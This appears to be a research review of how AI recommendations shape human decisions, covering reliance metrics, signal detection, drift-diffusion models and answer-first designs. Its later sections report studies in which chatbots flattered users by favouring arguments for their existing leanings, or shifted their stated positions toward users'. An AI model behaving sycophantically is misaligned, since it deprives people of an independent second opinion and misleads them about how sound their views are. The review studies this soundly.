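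Recording initial choices doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example where the recommendation has no effect, 500 people initially chose B, and 100 of them like A. When they choose again, 80 of those 100 pick A, and so do 80 of the other 400. So 160 of the 500, or 32%, switch without any influence. Those who switched choose A 50% of the time afterwards, compared with 24% for those who kept B. People are usually more consistent than this when the choices are minutes apart, so the example exaggerates the effect. Measuring by how much requires a group that chooses twice without a recommendation.

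### The same mistake in free-choice experiments

Psychologists made a similar comparison for decades while studying whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard free-choice experiment, which dates from 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. Ratings usually rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that these shifts can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

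Chen and Risen illustrate the problem with an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). The researchers found three items that a child had rated equally, which Chen and Risen call apple, banana and cherry. A child who chose the apple over the banana then chose between the banana and the cherry. Children picked the item they had rejected only 37% of the time. Children who received the first item at random instead of choosing it picked the equivalent item 53% of the time. Egan and colleagues had expected 50% if choosing made no difference, and concluded that rejecting an item made children like it less.

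But equal ratings rarely mean that a child likes three things exactly equally. There are six possible orders of preference, and choosing the apple over the banana leaves three:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The banana beats the cherry in only one of them. If preferences never changed, about 33% of children should therefore pick the banana, so 37% is no evidence of a change.

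Chen and Risen then measured how much of the usual effect comes from this kind of selection. Participants ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some made this choice before the second ranking and others after it. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one when people chose before the second ranking. It gained 1.75 places when they chose afterwards, although that choice couldn't have affected either ranking. In the second experiment, with 100 people, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

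Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), agree that the standard design is flawed but dispute Chen and Risen's mathematical proof. They show that stable preferences don't always make the chosen item appear to rise, and can even make it appear to fall. The proof does hold when the two items start with equal ratings. They also describe a way to avoid the flaw, in which the experimenter randomly picks an item for the participant to choose and makes that choice almost certain by pairing it with something the participant dislikes. The experiment in *Does choice change preferences* also randomised, in effect, which options people chose, and then recorded whether they chose them more often later.

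*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw and still found an effect (d = 0.40). Choices therefore both reveal preferences and change them. The same is probably true of accepting a recommendation, which supports the consistency route to carry-over. The difference between randomised groups includes any change that accepting causes, but not the preferences that made people accept.

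### Developers who chose when to use a model

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work for an hour each. They split the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or writing a prompt, and judged whether each showed a cognitive bias. They found a bias in 456 of the 808 actions that involved an LLM (56.4%) and in 527 of the 1,205 that didn't (43.7%). They conclude that LLM-assisted programming "increases both bias likelihood and reversal rates", where a reversal is an action that the developer later undoes or discards.

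The study can't support the word "increases", because nobody assigned the developers to use an LLM. They worked on their own projects, picked their own tools and decided when to use them. One developer said he "did not want to deal with HTML", asked ChatGPT for a complete solution and pasted it in without reviewing it. His dislike of HTML came before the prompt and may explain both why he used the model and why he skipped the review. Without ChatGPT, he might have pasted code from a website just as carelessly.

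Some of the association could also come from the definitions. Two of the bias categories, preferring suggestions from an automated source and treating the tool as human, apply mostly to actions that involve an LLM. But this can't be the main explanation. When Zhou and colleagues used a list of biases that predates LLMs, they still found biases in 53.7% of actions with an LLM and, going by their totals, 42.7% of those without.

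An earlier study that used this list, before LLMs were available, found biases in 45.7% of developers' actions, compared with 47.1% overall for the 14 developers. If LLMs made developers much more biased, a larger rise might be expected, though different people and projects make this a rough comparison. The small difference fits the idea that developers now turn to an LLM when they would have cut corners anyway.

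It is also unclear how much harm the biases did. Developers reversed 29.8% of the biased actions that involved an LLM and about 29% of the unbiased ones. The statistical tests assumed that all 2,013 actions were independent, but one person's successive actions tend to be alike, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest.

A randomised version would be practical. Each developer could list her tasks for the day and toss a coin to decide which ones to do with an LLM. Tasks assigned to the LLM would stay in that group even if she ignored the model, because excluding them would bring back the selection problem.

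### The same accuracy with different errors

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the researcher must still choose what to measure. Accuracy is a common choice, but it can stay the same while people's decisions change considerably.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 invoices, half of them fraudulent. Her hit rate, H, is the share of fraudulent invoices that she flags. Her false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest ones that she flags. Signal detection theory assumes that each invoice gives her some impression of fraud, stronger on average for fraudulent ones, and that she flags it if the impression passes a certain point. Two numbers then describe her decisions:

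d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells fraudulent invoices from honest ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she flags an invoice as fraudulent. It is 0 if she is equally ready to say "fraud" and "honest", positive if she is reluctant to say "fraud", and negative if she says it readily.

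| | Fraud flagged | Honest invoices flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With the model | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

With the model, the auditor is no more accurate and no better at telling fraudulent invoices from honest ones, but she accuses twice as many honest suppliers. On a test with only fraudulent invoices, she would have appeared to improve from 60% to 80%. The all-"positive" test in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* has this problem.

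### *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind among 290 people solving word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's output came from GPT-4 and was prepared in advance to be right 70% of the time.

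The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions. Compared with the group without AI, the criterion was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and the tool. It was also 0.09 lower in the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, but this difference was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lead people to require less evidence.

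Another explanation is that people sometimes copied the AI. Suppose a participant working alone finds 40% of the themes that are present and reports 10% of those that are absent, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a criterion, c, of 0.77. She then copies the AI on a random fifth of the puzzles, and it is right 70% of the time whether or not the theme is present. Her rates become 46% and 14%, her d′ falls to 0.98, her c falls to 0.59, and her accuracy rises from 65% to 66%. The criterion falls by 0.18, almost exactly as in the group that saw only a recommendation, because the AI says a theme is present more often than she does alone. She still judges the other puzzles as strictly as before.

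A researcher can tell these explanations apart by calculating the criterion separately for puzzles where the AI said "present" and puzzles where it said "absent". If people had generally lowered their standards, they would say "present" more often on both. If they were copying the AI, they would say "present" more often when the AI did and less often when it said "absent".

The split matters even more when recommendations shift people's criterion equally in both directions. Suppose the auditor from the invoice example starts from a neutral criterion. She lowers it by 0.5 when a model that is right 70% of the time labels an invoice "fraud", and raises it by 0.5 when the model labels one "honest". Calculated over all the invoices, her c would be 0, as if the model had not affected her criterion. Her d′ would rise from 1.09 to 1.36, as if she had become better at spotting fraud, although the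 gain would come from the model's recommendations.

Relying on the model like this is sensible. If her errors are independent of the model's and both kinds of error are equally bad, she would be most accurate moving her criterion by ln(0.7/0.3)/1.09, or about 0.78, in each direction. She would be giving the recommendation too much weight only if her shift were larger than that.

Benk and Miller also report that the criterion was lower in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten for two of the groups with recommendations, but not for the group without AI or the one that only explored the evidence. This may be a sign of change over time, but ten puzzles are very few for measuring a hit rate. If five of them contain the theme, the hit rate can take only six values, and Z is infinite at two of them (0% and 100%), so the result depends partly on how researchers adjust those extremes. The difference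 in criterion between seeing a recommendation and only exploring the evidence is also uncertain. It was about 0.10, with a standard error of probably around 0.06.

### What response times add

The time people take to decide can help show how a recommendation influenced them. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) explains the model's four main parameters. The drift rate is how quickly the evidence moves toward one boundary. The distance between the boundaries reflects how cautious the person is. The starting point may lie closer to one boundary, so that option needs less evidence to be chosen. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the question and pressing a key.

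A recommendation could move the starting point toward the recommended option, so that the person needs less evidence to choose it. Or it could change the drift rate, so that she reads the evidence as more favourable to that option. These two changes can produce the same choices at different speeds. In the following example, the evidence favours neither option, the boundaries are two units apart and the noise has its standard size.

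| Effect of the recommendation | Accepts it | Average decision time when accepting | When rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point moves from 50% to 65% of the way to the recommended option | 65% | 0.77 s | 1.17 s |
| Evidence drifts toward the recommended option at 0.31 units per second | 65% | 0.97 s | 0.97 s |

If people start out closer to accepting, they accept quickly and take longer to reject. If the drift (the average rate at which they accumulate evidence) changes instead, both answers take equally long. The acceptance rate alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

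Researchers have used the model to study how people influence each other's decisions. In *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, other players' choices shifted the starting point, and the shift was smaller when players were prompted to decide against the others. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* found that advice moved the starting point in younger children but changed the drift rate in those aged 12 to 14. Children of different ages may therefore follow the same advice through different processes.

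Neither the starting point nor the drift rate identifies deference. People may start closer to the recommended option because they know the LLM is usually right, which is reasonable, or because they are anchored on the recommendation or uneasy about disagreeing. A change in drift could mean that they understood a good argument, or that the recommendation made them notice only the evidence on its side. People who copy the recommendation without looking at the evidence accept it quickly, which a researcher could easily mistake for a shifted starting point.

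The estimates can also mislead. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in research on traffic, warns that a model may fit better with a movable starting point even if people had no prior leaning. The parameters can trade off, so that a change in one looks like a change in another. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* adds that researchers often let the starting point and drift rate vary between decisions to account for unusually fast and slow errors. That flexibility makes the clear contrast in the table harder to find in real data.

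Timing also matters, because a person who makes an initial choice has already gathered evidence by the time the recommendation appears. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* dealt with this by modelling only the revised decisions and treating the initial ones as independent judgments. In such a design, the starting point for the revision depends on both the person's first answer and the advice.

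Drift-diffusion models work best with many quick decisions between two options, such as accepting or rejecting a one-word label every few seconds. In a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot, people spend most of the time reading and typing, and there is no single accumulation of evidence to model.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong recommendations

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions depend on how the decision turned out. Someone who follows a recommendation that was very likely to be right would count as over-relying if it turned out to be wrong.

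Guo and colleagues start with the switch fraction, which they call the reliance level. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, and picks the better answer.

Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 two-option questions. Sixty are routine, and the model is right on 80% of them. The other 40 are unusual, and the model is right on only 30%. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the routine questions and the person on the unusual ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct answers. Always following the model would give 60, and always following the person would give 40. Guo and colleagues call the 60 the rational baseline and the 76 the rational benchmark. The difference of 16 is the most anyone could gain over always following the model by combining the two sources.

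The table compares two people with the ideal.

| | Follows the model on routine questions | On unusual questions | Reliance level | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 76 |
| Ana | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 52 |
| Ben | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | 68 |

Ana follows the model exactly as often as she should, but can't tell when it is likely to be right. Ben can tell, but follows it too often. To separate the two faults, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score at each person's reliance level, which is 76 for Ana and 68 for Ben.

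reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − her score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Ben's loss is entirely reliance loss, (76 − 68)/16 = 0.5, while Ana's is entirely discrimination loss, (76 − 52)/16 = 1.5. Her loss exceeds 1 because she would have done better by always following the model. Showing Ana which questions are unusual might help her, but telling her to trust the model less would not.

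Even the ideal decision-maker accepts 12 wrong recommendations, because the model is wrong on 20% of the routine questions. The usual definition would count all 12 as over-reliance. Common alternatives also have gaps. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often examine responses to good and bad advice separately, or look only at whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone.

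Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

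In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by combining the participants' judgments with the AI's. The experiment could therefore show whether people followed the AI enough, but it could hardly show whether they could improve on it. The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

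The size of the discrimination loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker could know. If every question in a study is unique, the data can't show how often the model would be right on similar questions. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed answers as the true distribution, so their ideal decision-maker in effect always knew who was right. In the example above, this would raise the benchmark from 76 to 100 and add errors that nobody could have foreseen to Ana's and Ben's discrimination losses. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which avoids this problem, and report that their conclusions held.

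A low loss also doesn't show that a person assessed the model's reasons. Someone who has learned that the model is good at routine questions could justifiably defer to all 60 recommendations without reading any explanations, and make no avoidable errors.

### A design that combines these methods

A researcher could recruit several hundred grants officers, ask them to choose between pairs of projects, and randomly assign each officer to one of three groups. The first group sees recommendations from a model that always recommends the project whose team has the better track record. The second group's model always recommends the project with the more novel method. The third group sees no recommendations. In most pairs, the two criteria favor different projects, so the two models make opposite recommendations.

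All three groups go through the same four phases:

1. They judge 20 pairs alone, which gives a baseline.
2. They judge 40 pairs, with a recommendation in the first two groups. On a random half of these pairs, they make an initial choice first.
3. They judge 20 of those 40 pairs again and 20 new ones, all without a model.
4. Two weeks later, they do the same with the other 20 old pairs and 20 more new ones.

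The last two phases use different pairs, so nobody can repeat an answer from the third phase in the fourth. The following results are made up. Except in the last row, each percentage is the share of choices that went to the project with the better track record, counting only pairs on which the models disagree.

| Effect | Comparison | Made-up result |
|---|---|---|
| Influence while the recommendation is visible | Track-record group minus novelty group, phase 2 | 70% − 34% = 36 points |
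| Carry-over on old pairs | Same two groups, old pairs, phase 3 | 62% − 42% = 20 points |
| Carry-over to new pairs | Same two groups, new pairs, phase 3 | 56% − 45% = 11 points |
| Memory and consistency | Carry-over on old pairs minus carry-over to new pairs | 20 − 11 = 9 points |
| Fading on new pairs | Carry-over to new pairs in phase 3 minus the same in phase 4 | 11 − 7 = 4 points |
| Change in skill | Accuracy on new pairs with one clearly better project, both model groups minus the third group | 81% − 85% = −4 points |

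Every comparison includes all the officers in a group, whether or not they accepted the recommendations, so prior preferences can't explain the differences between groups, except by chance. The group without a model shows how often officers switch without recommendations. It also shows whether the two models were equally persuasive. If 50% of that group's choices in phase 2 go to the project with the better track record, one model moved choices by 20 percentage points and the other by 16.

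On old pairs, 20 of the original 36 points remained, or 56%. This is the share of changed choices that lasted, but only if a recommendation affects later choices solely by changing the choice people make at the time. The autocomplete experiments in *Science Advances* give reason to doubt that assumption, because attitudes moved even among people who accepted no suggestions.

So far, the design separates influence from prior preference but not deference from reasoning. To separate those two, the researcher can randomly vary the reasons and include some recommendations that officers know are random, as in the experiments described earlier. She can calculate d′ and c from the pairs with one clearly better project, and apply Guo and colleagues' framework using the initial choices on half of the pairs.

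Detecting the smaller effects takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point carry-over to new pairs, the researcher needs about 320 independent choices in each group. For the same chance of detecting the 4-point fading, which is a difference between two differences, she needs about 4,900 in each group in each phase. Twenty choices by one officer count as fewer than 20 independent choices because they all reflect that officer's tastes. Dropout before the fourth phase could also make the groups less comparable, since officers who disliked their model may be the first to leave.

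## Changing the order and form of recommendations to reduce deference

In the grants experiment, officers make an initial choice on only half of the pairs, because committing to an answer may change how they treat the recommendation that follows. Such an effect would complicate the research, but it could be useful to designers of advice tools, since people who have already answered may be harder to mislead, though they may also be harder to help.

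### What answering first could change

Suppose an insurance assessor estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars, and a model recommends an estimate for each one. In a recommendation-first format, she sees the model's estimate together with the photographs. In an answer-first format, she enters her own estimate, then sees the model's and can revise hers.

Someone who tends to anchor can anchor on her own estimate instead of the model's if she answers first. Suppose the model recommends a cost estimate of £6,000, and she considers anything from £4,000 to £5,000 plausible. If she starts from the model's figure, she adjusts down and stops at £5,000. If she starts from her own hasty estimate of £3,500, she adjusts up and stops at £4,000. Answering first leaves her further from the recommendation, but whether it makes her more accurate depends on the true cost.

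If she is prone to automation bias, answering first makes her examine the photographs before there is a recommendation to accept. She then already knows about the cracked headlight when the model's figure leaves it out. This should mainly help her reject wrong recommendations, because what she has seen will usually support the right ones. The benefit disappears if she types in a rough guess to get to the recommendation sooner.

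She may also want to stay consistent with what she entered, which works against any pressure to conform. In Deutsch and Gerard's line experiments, students who signed their first answers conformed less often than students who erased them. But wanting to be consistent doesn't help her tell good recommendations from bad ones, so she would reject more of both.

### Radiologists and flagged X-rays

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with the help of an AI. The AI, a set of image-recognition networks, gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

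Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. The answer-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and its switch fraction was about 5%.

These revisions allow a rough estimate of how much the flags influenced each group. In 47 of them, a radiologist adopted a flagged finding that she had not marked at first. The AI flagged about 1,160 of the group's diagnoses (11%), so the revisions raised the share of flagged findings marked as present by about 4 percentage points, from 61% to 65%. If the other group would also have marked 61% without help, seeing the flags from the start raised its share by 10 points. With so few radiologists, differences between the groups could explain part of that increase.

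A comparison around the 60% threshold gives similar evidence. Findings with 55–59% confidence should be about as convincing as those with 60–65%, but only the latter were flagged. In the recommendation-first group, participants marked 20% of these unflagged findings as present and 48% of the flagged ones, a rise of 28 points. In the answer-first group, the share rose 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Most of that rise can't be due to the flags, because this group rarely revised its answers. The 13-point difference between the two rises is therefore a better estimate of the flags' extra influence than the full 28 points.

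Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced agreement with it whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the answer-first group was correct 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the recommendation-first group. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. If the AI was right on 94% of these findings, as it was overall, answering first lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, because the loss applied to far more findings than the gain. The standard errors are large enough that the true effect could be a gain.

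Overall accuracy was 91% for the recommendation-first group and 90% for the other group. Both figures are below the 93% a radiologist would have scored by marking nothing, because only 7% of the findings were present.

### Defendants and a mistaken AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. One group gave its own judgment first and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating first and then gave its own judgment on a screen that no longer showed the rating.

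The first experiment had 150 participants and three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one. On that case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. The wrong rating therefore influenced people, but this comparison doesn't show that answering first protected them, because the more accurate group had not yet seen the rating. Once they had seen it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 25 points, so a useful benefit remains possible.

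Only 10 of the 74 people who answered first and 15 of the other 76 accepted the wrong rating outright. But the number of correct answers in the answer-first group fell from 49 to 32 after people saw the rating. At least seven people who were initially correct must have switched to the third available answer, a "medium" probability of guilt, an influence that counting only acceptances would miss.

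The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found almost no difference between the orders. The AI was wrong about three cases. When participants could see its ratings, 31.3% of the answer-first group and 29.5% of the other group were right on all three. In the answer-first group, 21.1% were persuaded by at least one wrong rating, compared with 24.2% in the other group.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that an AI's correct ratings help people less than its incorrect ratings harm them. In the first experiment, however, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's ratings were right about both cases that the AI had rated correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't seen the ratings yet. The benefit was not significant in the second experiment, but the researchers had deliberately made the statements clearer, which left less room for a correct rating to help.

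### Making people think before they see the recommendation

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested answering first and two other ways of making people think. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In two designs, people saw its recommendation and an explanation immediately. The other three required people to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or click a button to see it.

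When the AI was wrong and people saw its choice of ingredient immediately, they accepted it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the other three designs, they accepted the AI's choice 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without the AI were right on 49% of the same meals, so the three designs recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy.

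Overall accuracy barely changed, at 56% with immediate recommendations and 57% with the other designs. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply how people did on the rest:

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

When the AI was right, accuracy apparently fell from 72% to 67%. The designs that made people think seem to have led them to reject more recommendations, both good and bad.

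The three designs did not differ significantly, so the improvement can't be credited to answering first in particular. Only about 45 people tried each design, but if the designs do work equally well, looking at the meal independently is the more likely explanation, because people who waited 30 seconds could study the meal but had entered no answer to stay consistent with.

### Half the overreliance and the same accuracy

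In a made-up example of the same trade-off, a person makes 100 decisions between two options, and the model is right in 80. She could have rejected all 20 wrong recommendations if she had checked them. A new design halves how many of these she accepts.

| | Before | With the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
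| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 68 + 12 = 80 |

Her acceptance of wrong recommendations falls by 40 percentage points and her acceptance of right ones by only 10. But there are four times as many right ones, so she loses eight correct decisions and gains eight. In general, a design improves accuracy only if

share of wrong recommendations × fall in their acceptance > share of right recommendations × fall in their acceptance

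Whether a design helps or harms can depend on how accurate the model is. With the same changes in acceptance, her accuracy would rise from 65% to 75% if the model were right 60% of the time, but fall from 91% to 84% if it were right 95% of the time.

Her accuracy is unchanged, but she has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If accepting a right recommendation counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, her d′ rises from 0.80 to 1.29. She has also become too reluctant to accept recommendations. With the same d′ and the best criterion for a model that is right 80% of the time, she would make about 83 correct decisions. Telling her how accurate the model is might get her closer to that.

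The design may also be worthwhile if some errors are worse than others. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 3 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1, the total harm from her errors falls from 52 units to 36.

### House prices and a language model

Introzzi compared the two orders using advice from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model. About 40 people estimated the asking prices of 60 London homes from photographs and descriptions. They judged 20 homes without advice, 20 with Gemini's estimate and reasons on the same page, and 20 by making a first estimate before seeing Gemini's advice. He expected people to stay closer to Gemini's estimate when they saw it from the start.

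People's estimates were off by an average of £84,802 when they saw Gemini's advice from the start and £79,004 when they answered before seeing it, compared with £125,411 without advice. Their final estimates differed from Gemini's by an average of £39,241 when they saw the advice from the start and £44,342 when they answered first. Neither difference between the two orders was significant.

People relied on Gemini heavily in both formats. Without advice, their estimates differed from Gemini's by £128,771 on average. The advice closed roughly two-thirds of that gap, about twice as much as people typically move toward a human adviser. This reliance was reasonable, since Gemini's average error was £66,250, about half of theirs.

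All participants judged 20 homes alone before getting any advice. This may have given them the habit of forming their own estimate first, even when Gemini's estimate appeared next to the photographs, which would make the two formats more alike.

Introzzi also sorted participants into clusters and found that some did much better with one order than the other. But a clustering program will divide people into groups even when they differ only by chance, and each person judged just 20 homes per format. The evidence would be stronger if the same people again did better with the same order on a second set of homes.

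### When the model knows the first answer

Introzzi prepared Gemini's estimates in advance, so participants' estimates couldn't affect them. In a conversation with a model, people often say what they think before they ask for advice, and its advice may then shift toward their view, as ChatGPT's did in the donation experiment.

*Beyond One-Way Influence*, a CHI 2026 paper by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, measured how much people and a chatbot each changed position when they debated. The 266 participants each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue against them, while a control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stated position moved substantially toward theirs, so their final agreement is a poor measure of the chatbot's influence. Both changed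 more when the chatbot had information about the participant's background and general opinions. Messages containing participants' personal stories were the most likely to be followed by a change in either position.

A model that accommodates people could also make them more confident in views they already held. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 participants, who each faced ten of 30 kinds of decision, including investing, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending another person "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then either decided without AI, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic (more flattering and agreeable).

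The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet final choices moved away from people's initial leanings. The gap in final choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among those who didn't talk to a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the gap to grow.

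One reason may be that people still heard many opposing arguments. If both sides have equally many possible arguments, the two figures imply that the chatbot raised about 75% of the supporting ones and 46% of the opposing ones. A person has probably already thought of some reasons for her own leaning, so the opposing arguments are more likely to be new to her. The more sycophantic chatbot had a 59-point bias toward supporting arguments and moved people away from their leanings less, but it didn't push them significantly further toward those leanings than having no chat did.

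These results don't show whether people weighed the arguments or deferred. The gap would also shrink if the chatbot gave everyone similar advice and they adopted it without thinking. The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of its advice was useful. The experiment also can't show what effect stating a leaning had, because everyone stated one.

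Accommodation can still deprive people of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 two-option questions and a model is right on 80, with independent errors. They disagree on 44 questions, and the model is right on 32 of those. If the model sees her answers first and switches to them on half of the disagreements, it corrects only 16 of her errors instead of 32. Its agreement also becomes weaker evidence that she is right. When the two agree, she is right 86% of the time if the model answered independently (48 of 56 questions), but only 69% of the time if it accommodated her (54 of 78).

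A tool can keep the model's recommendation independent of the person's first answer by recording that answer without passing it to the model, or by generating the recommendation before the conversation starts. The person would still assess the evidence independently. The model's answer could shift toward theirs later in the conversation, but they would have the original recommendation for comparison.

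### Delays, evidence, explanations and feedback

A delay gives people time to look at the problem themselves, so it should mainly reduce automation bias, but it does nothing if they only wait. Introzzi cites a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues in which delayed advice led to higher accuracy, but the meal experiment suggests that delays can also make people less likely to accept correct recommendations. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, extra time also did little to help people catch the AI's errors.

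When recommendations appear only on request, people who feel sure may never see one. They can't anchor on it or conform to it, but they also miss corrections they would have accepted. People who are confidently wrong need the advice most, while those whose confidence is justified lose little by not seeing it.

A model can also present evidence without recommending anything. In one of Benk and Miller's conditions, which did this, people's criterion shifted less than with recommendations. This format keeps people from accepting wrong recommendations but also right ones, so its drawback is greatest when the model is much more accurate than the person. The model can still steer people by selecting the evidence, as the sycophantic chatbots did with their arguments.

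Explanations should help people reject only the wrong recommendations, provided that checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem. Checking should have been easy in the meal experiment, because the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's errors came from overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. If it missed the rice, a participant could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet people who saw the explanation from the start were right on only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating each one. The experiment had no condition with recommendations but no explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations themselves made people more or less likely to accept the recommendations.

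Feedback on errors should correct misplaced trust, which matters for both automation bias and conformity. People learn from general warnings like those of Vicente and Matute that the model makes mistakes. Feedback can also show them where it makes those mistakes, which can help them keep accepting its correct recommendations. An assessor who learns only that the model was wrong on 20 of 100 cars may become more sceptical of all its figures. If she learns that 18 of those 20 were electric cars, she can check its figures for electric cars and accept most of the others.

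People can't easily work out such patterns without feedback. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people reviewed an algorithm's estimates and could adjust them. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes to the latter. Large errors may occur on cases that mislead both people and algorithms. If so, asking people to look harder would not help much.

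These designs also depend on people being willing to use them as intended. Radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for those who saw its output from the start, though this difference wasn't significant. Answering first didn't lengthen the task, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But every finding on their form was set to "no" by default, so a radiologist who thought the first step was pointless could have clicked straight through to the AI's answers.
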